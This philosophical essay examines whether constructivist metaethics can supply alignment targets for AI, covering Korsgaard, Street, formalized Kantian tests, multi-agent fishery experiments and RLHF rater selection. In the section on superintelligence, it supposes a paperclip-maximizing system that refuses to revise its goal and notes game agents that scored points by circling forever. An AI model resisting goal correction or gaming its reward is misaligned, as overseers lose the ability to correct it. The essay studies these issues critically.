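*Constitutivism* is any attempt to derive norms from the nature of agency. David Enoch objects to all such attempts by comparing agency to chess, whose rules bind people who have some reason to play. He imagines someone who is told that she can't count as an agent unless she aims at unifying herself. She replies that she is "perfectly happy being a shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks that aim. She performs "shmactions" instead of actions. To persuade her, constitutivists need to give her a reason to be an agent, and they can't get one from the rules of agency, just as nobody can get a reason to play chess from the rules of chess.

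Enoch (2010), in *Shmagency Revisited*, argues that even if agency has built-in norms, they may be just as arbitrary as the desires people happen to have. If so, the Kantian hasn't improved on an ordinary hypothetical reason.

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. It has the largest "jurisdiction" of any enterprise, since anyone who plays chess, quits or considers taking it up is exercising agency. It is also closed under reflection, because someone who asks whether agency is worth her time is still weighing reasons, which is what agents do. A chess player, by contrast, can stop playing to ask whether chess is worth her time. Even a person who decides to knock herself out has to choose a means and carry it through. So the shmagent must already be an agent to argue with us, and if she doesn't argue, there is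 no objection to answer.

Ferrero is right that nobody can argue their way out of agency, but it is less clear that this gives agency's norms any authority. Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, reports Enoch's objection that being unable to avoid doing something is no better a reason to think you should do it than the fact that you are doing it. Leffler thinks this misses Ferrero's point, since Ferrero wanted only to block the shmagent's question and leaves other constitutivists to explain where the authority comes from. This defense of Ferrero is fair, but it means his reply can't vindicate Korsgaard's norms on its own.

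Constitutivists also face a difficulty about which sort of agency people can't escape. Evan Tiffany, as Leffler describes his view, accepts that one can't argue without being an agent in some minimal sense, such as being able to act for reasons, but denies that this commits one to anything as strong as the categorical imperative. Leffler answers that this begs the question, since constitutivists think that there is only one relevant kind of agency and that it is demanding from the start. I find Tiffany more persuasive, because constitutivists are the ones claiming that everyone who argues has taken on a large commitment, so they should have to show it. Leffler himself reaches a similar position, arguing that a sophisticated shmagent could have practical reasons while standing outside agency as constitutivists define it.

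Another reply to Enoch is that constitutivists don't need a reason to be an agent, and that such a reason wouldn't help them. If it came from outside agency, constitutivism wouldn't explain all reasons, and if it came from inside, it would be one more of the reasons they were already trying to explain. They only need to show that the standards of agency give agents reasons to do other things, which could be true even if nobody had a reason to be an agent.

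This seems correct, and it makes the shmagent less important than she first appears. But inescapability doesn't explain why an activity's rules give us reasons to follow them. Suppose I invent a game whose rules require stealing food from children, and I find that I can't stop playing. I still have no reason to steal the food. Constitutivists have to explain what agency has that this game lacks.

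A developer who accepts error theory needs less from constructivism than a Kantian does. She thinks nothing has authority, so she isn't looking for it. An aim that everybody in fact shares would be enough for her, provided it has some content.

### Too little content

Samuel's *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism* (2023) describes a near-consensus that Kantian constructivism doesn't succeed in deriving moral norms from agency. Nothing recognizably moral follows from an account of agency thin enough for everyone to accept, and once the account is thick enough for morality to follow, a skeptic can deny that she is that kind of agent. Korsgaard herself says that her argument is "in one sense empty" until she has settled how people should conceive of themselves, which takes her to step 6.

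Samuel also fears that Korsgaard turns all of morality into duties that concern other people but aren't owed to them. If I promise myself to smile at strangers and then scowl at one, I have broken a promise, but I haven't wronged the stranger, except perhaps by being rude. Similarly, if I must respect you because otherwise I would fail to hold myself together as an agent, my duty seems merely to concern you. Samuel calls this *social alienation*. He doesn't claim to have proved that Korsgaard can't avoid it, but many people find something off about a person who keeps her word to a friend for the sake of her own integrity.

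Samuel and Walden both respond by making relations with other people part of agency itself. For Korsgaard, an agent is someone who could stand in relations of recognition with others if there were any. Samuel prefers the view he finds in Fichte and Hegel, that a person becomes an agent only by recognizing actual people and being recognized by them. Walden thinks that a person's agency depends on whether others can interpret her, and that this obliges her to acknowledge their special authority. He expects only a general duty to respect persons to follow.

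These accounts have a more plausible starting point, since children do learn to give reasons by being asked for them. But a tyrant can get all the interpretation he needs from a few courtiers, and a skeptic will ask why the tyrant has to respect anyone else. Walden needs to show that agents depend on everyone, which is the step where he thought Korsgaard's argument failed.

Samuel recognizes that simply putting a social theory of agency into the old derivation would leave many of the old problems in place. He finds it more promising to treat mutual recognition as developing into concrete forms of social life. That would supply content, because actual societies have detailed expectations about promises, references and much else. But these expectations differ between societies, so the content would be contingent, and a developer with users in many societies would again have to choose among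 them.

### Would a capable AI be moral without training?

If Korsgaard's argument worked, it might seem that developers could let a machine work out morality for itself. By "humanity" she means a reflective nature, so a machine that reflected on its desires would have humanity too, and if it thought the matter through, it would find that it was committed to valuing everyone.

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, examines two other arguments for the same hope. Both oppose Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips, and which turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

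Some philosophers argue that moral reasoning draws on the same abilities as other reasoning, so a superintelligence would be good at both. Dung accepts that it might write excellent ethics papers. But if its only goal is to make paperclips, it has no motive to act on their conclusions. It could reconsider that goal, but the goal itself would give it a good reason not to change, since changing would probably mean fewer paperclips.

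The other argument is metaethical. Its premises are that there are moral truths, that a superintelligence would know them, and that nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without being motivated to do it. Its conclusion is that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and 41% toward *internalism*, the claim about motivation. An error theorist rejects the first premise. Dung thinks the argument fails even if all three are true, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns people into paperclips, an internalist concludes that it wasn't sincerely making a moral judgment, which doesn't make the machine any less dangerous.

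Dung doesn't discuss Korsgaard, but the same reply works against her. If "agent" means a creature that steps back from its desires and asks whether to endorse them, then a machine that plans, persuades and makes paperclips without this reflection is what Enoch calls a "shmagent", and her argument doesn't apply to it. Such a machine is quite easy to imagine, even though a human shmagent is hard to imagine, and Ferrero allows that things utterly indifferent to agency can exist. If "agent" means anything that pursues goals competently, the machine is an agent, but nothing moral follows from its being one.

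Even a machine that reflected in the right way might not behave well. Korsgaard distinguishes the authority of reflection from its power, and she points out that people often fail to do what they have concluded they should. If her argument is sound, the machine would be committed to valuing people, but it might not actually value them.

Dung also has some evidence from how developers build these systems. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximize a reward its designers specify, and they can train very capable systems on silly rewards. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever. He leaves open whether the much broader abilities of a superintelligence could develop under just any reward, and his point may not apply to systems trained in other ways. Still, nothing here would justify leaving out the training.

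### Labels from the universal-law test

Even if the derivation fails, its procedure may still be usable. Kant's *universal-law test* asks whether everyone could act on a maxim without contradiction. To apply it, a developer would state the maxim behind a response, suppose that everyone acts on it, and look for a contradiction. A reward model could then learn from responses labeled "permissible" or "prohibited", as it would from raters' choices.

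The test is whether a maxim would still work if everyone acted on it, not whether anyone would like the resulting world. If everyone who needed money promised falsely to repay it, lenders would stop believing such promises, and the false promise would no longer get anyone money. On the reading Korsgaard favors, a maxim fails if everyone's acting on it would defeat its purpose. An older reading, on which a maxim fails only if the act itself would become impossible, handles promises well but not killing, because killing stays possible whatever everyone else does.

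Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, programmed the test into Isabelle, software that searches for formal proofs. Her definitions are, slightly simplified:

- A maxim is a triple (C, A, G), read as "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G".
- A person wills the maxim if she does A whenever C holds.
- The maxim is effective for her if G comes about exactly when she wills it.
- The maxim isn't universalizable if, once everyone wills it, it stops being effective for her.
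- If a maxim isn't universalizable, it is prohibited.

Singh found that this rule produces contradictions unless it excludes maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". With that restriction, the program proves that lying is prohibited and that joking is permissible because a joke can succeed without anyone believing it. It also permits lying to a murderer who comes to the door and hides his purpose. She added assumptions from Korsgaard's treatment of that case, but notes that they were too weak to yield a prohibition and that the proof didn't use them.

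Singh wrote eight tests of whether a system is faithful to Kantian ethics. For example, obligations must never conflict, and the system must be able to prohibit killing as well as lying. Her version passed all eight, an earlier formalization by Moshe Kroy passed two, and the underlying logic without any Kantian rule passed none. These results count for less because she checked her version against the tests while developing it. They show that a program can contain Kant's rule in the form she intended, but not that it can judge real cases well.

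Taylor Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, extends this work with a logic that represents causes and purposes directly. He proves three maxims impermissible: making a false promise to get money for travel, murdering a rival candidate to get a job, and never helping anyone in order to have more leisure. In the first proof, an agent named Karli wills a world where everyone who wants travel money makes false promises. Nobody in that world believes such promises, so they don't bring in any money. But Karli is also acting on her maxim, so she takes her promise to be a way of getting money. She therefore wills both that the promise gets her money and that it doesn't.

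The proof depends on some background facts, including Taylor Olson's very strong assumption that people believe promises to repay only if *nobody* in their world makes false ones. Actual lenders keep lending even though some borrowers lie. He recognizes the problem and says that future versions will need to represent ideas like "few" and "most". Until they do, the logic can't distinguish a world where a few borrowers lie from one where so many lie that lenders stop believing them.

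In the job reference example, suppose the user's maxim is broad: "I will put a false claim in a reference to help a friend get a job." If everyone did this, employers would stop believing references, and the false claim would no longer help. The maxim fails, so the letter gets the label "prohibited".

Now suppose the maxim is narrow: "When a friend has been out of work for a year and would do the job well, and the employer can't check, I will help her get the job by saying that she once supervised a team of five." If everyone in that situation did this, there would be some more false references, but probably not enough to stop employers from believing references, so the claim would still help. The maxim passes, and the same letter counts as permissible.

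Kantians call this the *tailoring* problem. Singh's example is "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money", which passes the test because there are so few John Does. She wants to exclude morally irrelevant circumstances, but admits that this requires an account of which ones are relevant. A harmless act can also fail the test if its maxim is badly described. Critics have worried that a man who wants to marry a man fails, because if all men did so, no more children would be born. Kantians reply that his maxim is really to marry the person he loves, and one has to know something about why people marry to see that this is the better description.

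Taylor Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims to stop people from tailoring them. But a person can tailor the description of the act instead, and Olson points out that a murder by Karli might pass the test if she described it as destroying a collection of cells. He also counts a surgeon cutting into a *willing* patient as permissible, though the patient's willingness looks like a circumstance. He concludes that describing maxims properly probably still takes moral judgment. An error theorist can't treat that judgment as perceiving which descriptions are morally correct. The test is underdetermined, so whoever writes the descriptions decides many of the labels.

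A developer can reduce the problem without appealing to morality. She could ask which circumstances make a difference to the user. If the user would have wanted the false claim after a month of unemployment, the year isn't part of the user's maxim. The developer could also consider the assistant's own policy, since a single model may write letters for a great many people. The assistant can't check whether a friend has been out of work for a year, and users would soon learn to claim that the friend has. In practice, the narrow policy would become more like the broad one, so a company that wants employers to trust its assistant's letters has a good reason to test the broad maxim. But this reason depends on wanting that trust, and a company with other aims could choose differently.

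Language models can also use universalization less formally, by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) cites earlier evidence that this question shapes people's moral judgments in social dilemmas, and tests the question on groups of AI agents that share a resource, such as a fishery. The experimenters added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Excluding two combinations that already lasted as long as possible, groups with this sentence sustained the resource for four months longer on average. They also gathered 29 more units of it, and their efficiency rose by 24%.

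*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) repeated the fishery experiment with more models. Without the added sentence, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were among the few that kept the fish from running out for all twelve months. Groups that failed had usually taken more than 70% of the fish in the first month and ran out of fish within a month or two. The added sentence didn't help the Llama-2 models or Qwen-2.5-7B at all. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so their failures are weak evidence about current ones.

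It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from universalizing. The added sentence also stated the largest sustainable catch, which the agents would otherwise have had to work out, and a group told only that number might have done as well. The agents also had something to lose by overfishing, since they would soon have no fish themselves. The user who wants a single false reference has much less to lose if employers eventually stop believing references, because by then her friend will have the job.

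## Humean constructivism: norms that follow from what one already values

The user who wants a single false reference may lose nothing if employers stop believing references, so whether she has a reason to leave out the false claim seems to depend on what else she cares about. She might care about the employer, or about the applicant who would otherwise get the job, or only about her friend. Humean constructivists think that all of a person's reasons depend in this way on what she already values, and they reject Korsgaard's claim that being an agent commits everyone to valuing humanity.

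Sharon Street developed the view in a series of papers from 2008 onward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks it is the view that remains after realism and Kantian constructivism fail. Street concludes that claims about what people have reason to do are true or false relative to somebody's point of view, whereas an error theorist would conclude that moral claims are untrue.

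### How one value leads to another

Street starts from the practical standpoint, the standpoint of any creature that takes some things to be good, bad or worth doing. She describes this standpoint without saying which things those are. She holds that to value something is to judge that one has a reason to promote it, and that such judgments motivate by their nature. On her view, someone who says that exercise is worthwhile but has no motivation at all to do it isn't making that judgment.

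Valuing one thing also involves a commitment to others. Suppose a woman judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, and she knows that only a plane will get her there. If she then says that she has no reason whatever to board a plane, Street thinks she can't have meant what she said about Rome. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a seminar handout on Street's work, sets out how she gets from this observation to a claim about the woman's reasons. Slightly simplified, the argument runs:

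1. Anyone who judges that she must get to Rome, and sees that only a plane will do, also judges that she has a reason to take a plane.
2. If only a plane will do but she doesn't know it, she still has a reason to take one by her own lights.
3. So the judgment that she has a reason to take a plane withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other values.
4. So she has a reason to take a plane.

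According to Humean constructivism, A has a reason to do X if and only if the judgment that she has one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgments about reasons. Scrutiny means checking the judgment against her other values and the relevant facts, whether or not she has noticed how they bear on it. In *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, Guardo calls this a subjectivist view because A's reasons depend on what she in fact values.

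The view still allows people to be wrong about their reasons, sometimes badly, which Mitchell (2023), in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, counts among its strengths. Beth judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. She has a fatal peanut allergy and doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts. Street says that the deeper judgment takes precedence, and that its depth depends on how strongly Beth holds it and how central it is to her values. For nearly everyone, the judgment about a long life is deeper, so Beth has conclusive reason not to eat the chili. An assistant that knew the ingredients would serve her by warning her, even if she had only asked how long to reheat the bowl.

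Depth is not always a good guide. A man whose parents taught him that crying is shameful may hold that judgment strongly, and it may affect much of what he does, although he would like to be rid of it. Michael Bratman has argued against Street that people can be alienated from their own evaluative judgments in this way. Mitchell-Yellin, in *Aligning with the Good*, replies that this is no problem for Street, since people must be able to repudiate their old values to take an active part in changing them. That seems right, but until the man has finished changing, an assistant meant to act on his values still has to determine whether this judgment is one of them.

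The handout's main objection is to step 4. The concept of valuing may include the idea that someone who values an end is committed to the means, but the claim that this commitment gives her a real reason is a further, normative assumption. The assumption is easier to see when the judgment is about somebody else. If Alan judges that Beth must get to Rome, and a plane is the only way to get there, then Alan is committed to thinking that Beth has a reason to take a plane, but it doesn't follow that she has one.

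An error theorist doesn't need to settle this dispute. A modest error theorist can treat the woman's reason to take a plane as hypothetical, and a sweeping one can stop at step 3.

### Why agency leaves the content open

Street argues that the Kantian claim "if you are an agent, you must value your humanity" could mean two things. It could be a normative claim, that every agent has a reason to value her humanity whatever else she values. But constructivists are supposed to explain where reasons come from, and this would assume one at the outset. Or it could be a conceptual claim, like "to be a parent, you must have a child", which gives nobody a reason to do anything. A childless man doesn't have a reason to have a child so that he can count as a parent. Similarly, something that values nothing isn't an agent, but that doesn't give it a reason to start valuing things.

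Street thinks that agents must value something, and that valuing an end commits them to the means. But these requirements are formal. They determine what someone is committed to if she values getting to Rome, not whether Rome is worth visiting.

Some Kantians reply that a few means serve every end. Whatever a person wants to do, she has to be alive to do it, so she seems to have a reason to stay alive. This holds for most aims, though not, for example, if her only remaining aim is for her children to inherit her money soon. But it is little help to the Kantian, because it gives each agent a reason to protect only her own life and abilities. A machine that wanted only paperclips would have the same kind of reason, which would make it more dangerous.

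### The consistent Caligula

Philosophers often test the view with an imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula, whose aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. His values are consistent, since he has no affection for others or wish for a better reputation that would conflict with his cruelty. He also has no false beliefs about pain. He could still make an instrumental mistake, for instance by using a method of torture that kills his victims too quickly. But if he picks his methods well, he makes no mistake by his own standards, and Street accepts that he has reason to torture people.

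Street thinks such agents are possible but very unlike us. An ordinary cruel person also wants friends, or admiration, or to think well of himself, and on scrutiny these values often count against his cruelty. An agent with no such values would be stranger than any tyrant in history. Street's view also doesn't oblige the rest of us to put up with Caligula. His values give him reasons but give none to people who care about his victims, and those people have excellent reason to lock him up.

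This is fairly reassuring about people, since most of them grew up among others and need others' help, but less so about AI systems. A machine may never have had any affection for friends in the first place, and training can reward aims that no human has ever held.

Street also argues that a commitment can be contingent without being any weaker, and she compares it to love. A woman may know that if she had taken a different job, she would never have met her husband and would probably have loved someone else. She doesn't love him less when she thinks of this, and it would be odd to tell her that she should. Bratman objects that love's power to move people is different from its authority. The woman's love explains why she sits up with her husband when he is ill, but a critic can still ask whether it justifies her doing so.

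An error theorist may not mind this objection, because she doesn't expect any commitment to have authority over people who don't share it. But the comparison has another limit that matters to her. The woman's love gives her, but not her neighbor, a reason to sit up with her husband. Likewise, a developer's devotion to honesty gives her a good reason to build an honest assistant, but it doesn't by itself give a user who would prefer a more obliging assistant any reason to want an honest one.

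### Too many reasons, too few, or none

*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes two familiar complaints about constructivism. The first is that it seems to give people too many reasons, since it gives Caligula a reason to torture. The second is that it seems to give them too few. If a passerby doesn't judge that he has any reason to save a drowning child, and nothing else he values supports saving her, constructivism implies that he has no reason to save her, even if he would lose nothing by it.

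Derek Parfit raised similar objections to every theory that bases reasons on desires. Kirchin (2017), in *Reading Parfit*, explains that on such theories someone who wants to suffer great pain can have most reason to bring it about, which Parfit found unbelievable. In Parfit's best-known example, a man cares about pleasure and pain like anyone else, except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would book an agonizing operation for next Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on Wednesday.

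Error theorists can't use these examples to show that Street is mistaken, because the examples appeal to a kind of reason that error theorists reject. But the examples still show that if a developer designed an assistant to serve an agent's consistent values without looking at what those values were, the assistant would help Caligula find victims.

A less familiar problem concerns conflicting judgments. Suppose you judge that you ought to have the soup for lunch rather than the salad, and also that you ought to have the salad rather than the soup, while knowing that you can't have both. You hold both judgments at once, without hesitating between them, and neither is deeper than the other. Street's view seems to imply that you have made neither judgment, because judgments in open conflict don't count as genuine. Neither then gives you a reason, so you appear to have no reason to choose either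 dish, though both are cheap and tasty.

The natural reply is that you also judge you ought to eat lunch. But on Street's official principle, an end gives a person reasons only to take the *necessary* means to it, and neither dish is necessary. She could extend the principle to *sufficient* means, but killing yourself would also end your hunger, and most people would deny that hunger gives them even a slight reason to do that.

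This state must be rare among people. It may be easier to produce in a machine, because developers often train a model on the choices of many raters who disagree with one another. If the resulting model is equally committed to writing what users ask for and to protecting whoever reads it, its own standpoint may not settle what it should do about the job reference, and the developer will have to decide on some other basis.

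### Whether contingency makes a value arbitrary

Russ Shafer-Landau poses a dilemma for all constructivists, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses at length. If nothing constrains the procedure that constructs reasons, its results are arbitrary. If something does constrain it, that constraint isn't a result of the procedure, so at least one norm is not constructed and realism is true. Street answers by using only constraints that come with valuing anything at all, but Caligula satisfies those constraints.

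An error theorist can avoid this problem more easily by adding a constraint that excludes anyone whose values include torture, and saying openly that she adds it because she cares about the victims. This doesn't make her a realist, because she doesn't claim to have discovered the constraint, and her concern for the victims gives her a reason for it. The constraint is still contingent, like the woman's loyalty to her grandfather's football club.

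Julia Driver, in a chapter of Kirchin's collection, argues that this contingency isn't a vicious kind of arbitrariness, though she also tries to reduce the contingency. Human beings are social creatures who evaluate one another, and Driver thinks this shared practice supports some general rules that apply to all of them, so a person can fall short of the rules and correct herself. Dale Dorsey similarly holds that an immoralist goes wrong by being socially dysfunctional, even if he is consistent.

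Both proposals fit the way people learn to evaluate things, and they probably explain why the consistent Caligula is so hard to find. But they rely on an account of human nature that Driver leaves rather vague, and a creature can be capable of sympathy without having a reason to be governed by it. Dorsey also has to assume that healthy human practices converge, although different societies might have different moralities that work equally well. And neither proposal covers an agent that isn't a social animal.

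Street herself has looked for a less contingent basis for ethics. If every agent faced the same problem, and an ethical outlook were the best solution to it, then every agent would have a reason to adopt that outlook. In work from 2016, she suggests that the problem is loss, since anyone who is attached to things will eventually lose them. Her solution, which draws on Buddhism, is to identify with a bare awareness that belongs to no one in particular and so has nothing to lose. She thinks that compassion follows from this. One worry is that people who took up such an impersonal standpoint would become alienated from their own lives. For developers, a more basic problem is that the argument may not apply to AI systems, because nobody knows whether they are attached to anything they would mind losing.

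Mitchell proposes to count only the values that people hold during what psychologists call peak experiences. He imagines someone who watches the sunrise from the top of Kilimanjaro and feels a boundless love for all conscious creatures. Values held in such moments would probably make a kinder alignment target than values held on a crowded train. But Mitchell already favors kindness when he chooses the mountaintop over the train, and a cruel person like Caligula might have his peak experiences while torturing people.

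### Whose standpoint would supply the target?

On Street's account, a reason is always a reason *for* someone, so a developer who wants to build on it has to say whose values count. Suppose two developers at the same company disagree about the job reference but agree on the facts: the friend has never supervised anyone, she would do the job well, the employer won't check, and a better-qualified applicant will lose out. Nadia thinks an assistant should be loyal to the person using it, and that people who read references can look after themselves. Tom thinks it should be as honest with readers as with users.

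Both positions survive scrutiny. If Nadia only wanted users' friends to get jobs, her own values would count against the false claim, because an assistant that wrote such letters for everyone would soon make its letters worthless. But she values loyalty for its own sake and would stick to it even if that happened. If reminded that she may have to hire people herself, she says she would expect their assistants to be loyal to them and would check the letters' claims. Tom would leave out the claim even if the friend were his sister. Neither has overlooked anything, so Nadia has a reason to train the assistant to write the letter as requested, Tom has a reason to train it to leave the claim out, and no further fact makes one of them right.

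In one sense the developer's standpoint comes first whatever target she picks. A user's values give the user reasons, but they give the developer reasons only if she cares about what users want, or about something that serving them would bring about. The assistant doesn't have to share her tastes, since she may care a great deal about letting people live by their own. But if she hands the decision to someone else, her own values determine who gets it. "The developer" is also usually a company, and in this case it employs both Nadia and Tom.

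The user's standpoint is an attractive choice when the user is the only person affected. Beth's assistant should clearly go by Beth's values, and the main difficulty is finding out what they are, since people's behavior is an imperfect guide. When other people are affected, as the employer is by the reference, this choice leaves them out unless the user cares about them. A user may also have more than one standpoint. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) recounts Street's remark that if Parfit's man regrets the operation once Tuesday comes, the earlier and later stages of him are effectively at war. If he asks his assistant on Monday to book the agonizing operation for Tuesday, the assistant can act on either his Monday standpoint or his Tuesday one.

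The public's standpoint would bring in the employer and the other applicant. But a public isn't a creature that takes things to be good or bad, and combining its members' values can produce something that no consistent person could hold. Suppose that three people rank the possible responses to the job-reference request:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Letter as requested | Corrected letter | Refusal |
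| Ben | Corrected letter | Refusal | Letter as requested |
| Carla | Refusal | Letter as requested | Corrected letter |

Carla thinks an assistant should either write what people ask for or decline, but not correct it. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Most prefer the letter as requested to the corrected letter, most prefer the corrected letter to a refusal, and most prefer a refusal to the letter as requested. Majority preferences don't always form a cycle, but a developer who appeals to public opinion needs a rule for the cases where they do, and the public's values don't provide one.

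### Judging a system by its own values

The remaining candidate is the trained system itself. Developers could let a capable system work out what it has reason to do from its own values, which might seem fairer, or at least humbler, but it isn't clear that present systems have any values. The handout on Street warns that "judgment" can mean a state of mind or a mere utterance, and a model that produces the sentence "lying is wrong" has certainly made a judgment in the second sense. But suppose some system does value things in Street's sense.

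An AI system's values come from its training. A system trained by Nadia will value loyalty to users, and one trained by Tom will value honesty with readers. When Nadia's system writes the false claim into the letter, its judgment that it has reason to do so withstands scrutiny in light of its other values, and so does the opposite judgment of Tom's system. If a third developer thoroughly trained a system to enjoy deceiving employers, its judgment that it has reason to deceive them would also withstand scrutiny. Training produces both a system's conduct and the standard for judging it, so the conduct passes whenever the two are consistent.

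Full information wouldn't change this, because the third system could know exactly how the employers felt and enjoy the deception more.

One could object that human beings also judge their upbringing by values that natural selection and that same upbringing gave them. A woman who thinks that her parents raised her well may think so partly because of how they raised her. Humean constructivists accept this and see no reason for her to give up her values. But her parents couldn't have consulted her adult values when deciding how to raise her, and they didn't need to, because they had values of their own. Similarly, the woman with the season ticket has good reasons to support her club, but her love of the club couldn't have helped anyone decide, before her birth, which city she should grow up in. A developer choosing between Nadia's training and Tom's can't decide by consulting the finished systems'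 values either, because each system would recommend the training that produced it.

The test does catch some failures. If a system is deeply committed to honesty but still writes the false claim when a user pleads with it, it fails by its own standards, and its developers learn that something in the training went wrong. But they still don't know what to change, because training away its commitment to honesty would also make the system consistent.

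## Learning values from people's judgments

A developer who can't consult the finished system's values can instead train the system on people's choices between pairs of responses. But she has to decide whose choices to collect and how much she can infer from them about what those people value.

### From comparisons to scores

Suppose raters compare two replies to the user's request. Response A is a job reference without the false claim, and response B is the same letter with it. A reward model gives each response a score, and developers adjust the model until its scores predict the raters' choices as closely as possible. The usual formula for the prediction is

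P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that a rater prefers A to B, r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The formula gives 50% if the scores are equal, about 73% if A scores one point higher, and about 88% if A scores two points higher. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions.

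A developer can also use the formula to infer the gap from raters' choices. If a share P of raters prefers A, the gap is ln(P/(1 − P)), where ln is the natural logarithm.

Developers then use the scores to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that some newer methods train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but these depend on the raters in the same way. Developers who use a reward model usually also penalize the assistant for moving far from its earlier behavior, because otherwise it may produce strange text that happens to score well.

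This procedure can turn a modest majority into a nearly uniform policy. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, the honest letter, which gives a score gap of about 0.41, and suppose the assistant originally wrote the two letters equally often. If the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the best balance between score and penalty multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.41/0.1), or about 60. The assistant then writes A about 98% of the time.

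### Whose judgments count

Suppose the raters come from two groups. Among people who hire for a living, 90% prefer the letter without the false claim, and among people who are looking for work, only 30% do. The gap between the scores then depends on how many of each the developer recruits:

| Raters | Share preferring A | r_A − r_B |
|---|---|---|
| Hirers only | 90% | +2.20 |
| Equal numbers of each | 60% | +0.41 |
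| One hirer for every three job seekers | 45% | −0.20 |
| Job seekers only | 30% | −0.85 |

With equal numbers of hirers and job seekers, training favors the honest letter. With one hirer for every three job seekers, it favors the false one, and under the same penalty as before the assistant would write the honest letter only about 12% of the time. Training favors the false letter whenever hirers make up less than a third of the raters. The change comes entirely from which raters the developer hired, since nobody has changed their mind or misread a letter.

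If a reward model learns only the pooled figure, that 60% of choices favored A, it also can't distinguish two groups with firm, opposite views from one group whose members all slightly favor A. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that pooling judgments in this way determines which views the learning system can still detect.

Real raters disagree a great deal. *Whose Gold?* (2026) finds that in a dataset where two screened experts judged each item, the two disagreed 50.1% of the time. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. Separate models trained on different groups' ratings differed in behavior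 by roughly three to five percentage points.

Those differences are smaller than the one in the invented example. People within each group also disagreed a lot, so "what women prefer" is an average that many women would reject. How the researchers handled disagreement seems to have mattered more than which group they asked. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training on the majority's verdict for each response.

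Coyne thinks developers need to know what raters are for before they can decide whom to hire, and he distinguishes three roles. In the first, which he calls extension, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case. OpenAI took this approach in 2022 with InstructGPT, an early assistant. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences", and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If a company that screened this way preferred the honest letter, it would fill its pool with raters who think the same way.

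In the second role, raters provide evidence, such as whether a response is accurate or whether most people would find it offensive. In the third, a representative group of raters has authority, like a small legislature, and its choices give developers a reason to act even when the developers think the group is wrong.

If error theory is true, raters can't provide evidence of moral facts, but they can still provide evidence of what a community thinks. Treating raters as an extension of the designers requires only that the designers have preferences. Giving raters authority is harder to reconcile with error theory, because Coyne traces that authority to moral or other practical norms such as consent and fairness. An error theorist could still treat raters' authority as an institution, like promising, that a company sets up and agrees to follow.

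Which raters a company needs depends on their role. Extension calls for people who agree with the company, while authority calls for a representative sample. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) tests the use of a representative sample by choosing raters by lottery so that they match the population. But the raters can't choose between the roles for the developer, because she has to do that before she knows whom to ask. Coyne also warns against mixing the roles dishonestly. A company that advertises public input while overruling raters who disagree with it makes itself look less responsible for the results than it is.

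A larger pool of raters won't help if some have no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that the method assumes each rater has a preference between the two responses and that the task captures it. Some people have settled views about reference letters that contain false claims, but others have never thought about them and choose a response only because the task requires it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that judgments vary with fatigue and interface design, and that longer answers tend to look more helpful. A rater who picks the letter with the false claim may do so because she values loyalty to friends or because the extra sentence makes the letter look more helpful.

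### The same behavior and opposite goals

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behavior alone can't reveal which of these explanations is right, however much of it one observes.

They divide a person into two parts. The *reward function* R scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants to take it. The *planner* p, which includes her biases and mistakes, turns those wants into behavior. Her behavior, or *policy*, is π = p(R), and an observer sees only π.

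Now define a planner −p that does with any reward function whatever p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

So the pair (−p, −R) produces the same behavior as (p, R). For example, a woman who wants her friend to get a job and acts sensibly will write a good reference, send it on time and suggest interview questions. A woman who wants her friend *not* to get the job, but always picks the worst means to her ends, will do the same things.

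Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what a person would do in every situation, so the usual advice for learning what she wants, which is to watch her in new situations, doesn't help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that experiments in changed environments can sometimes separate reward functions that fit the same choices, but this observer would already know the results.

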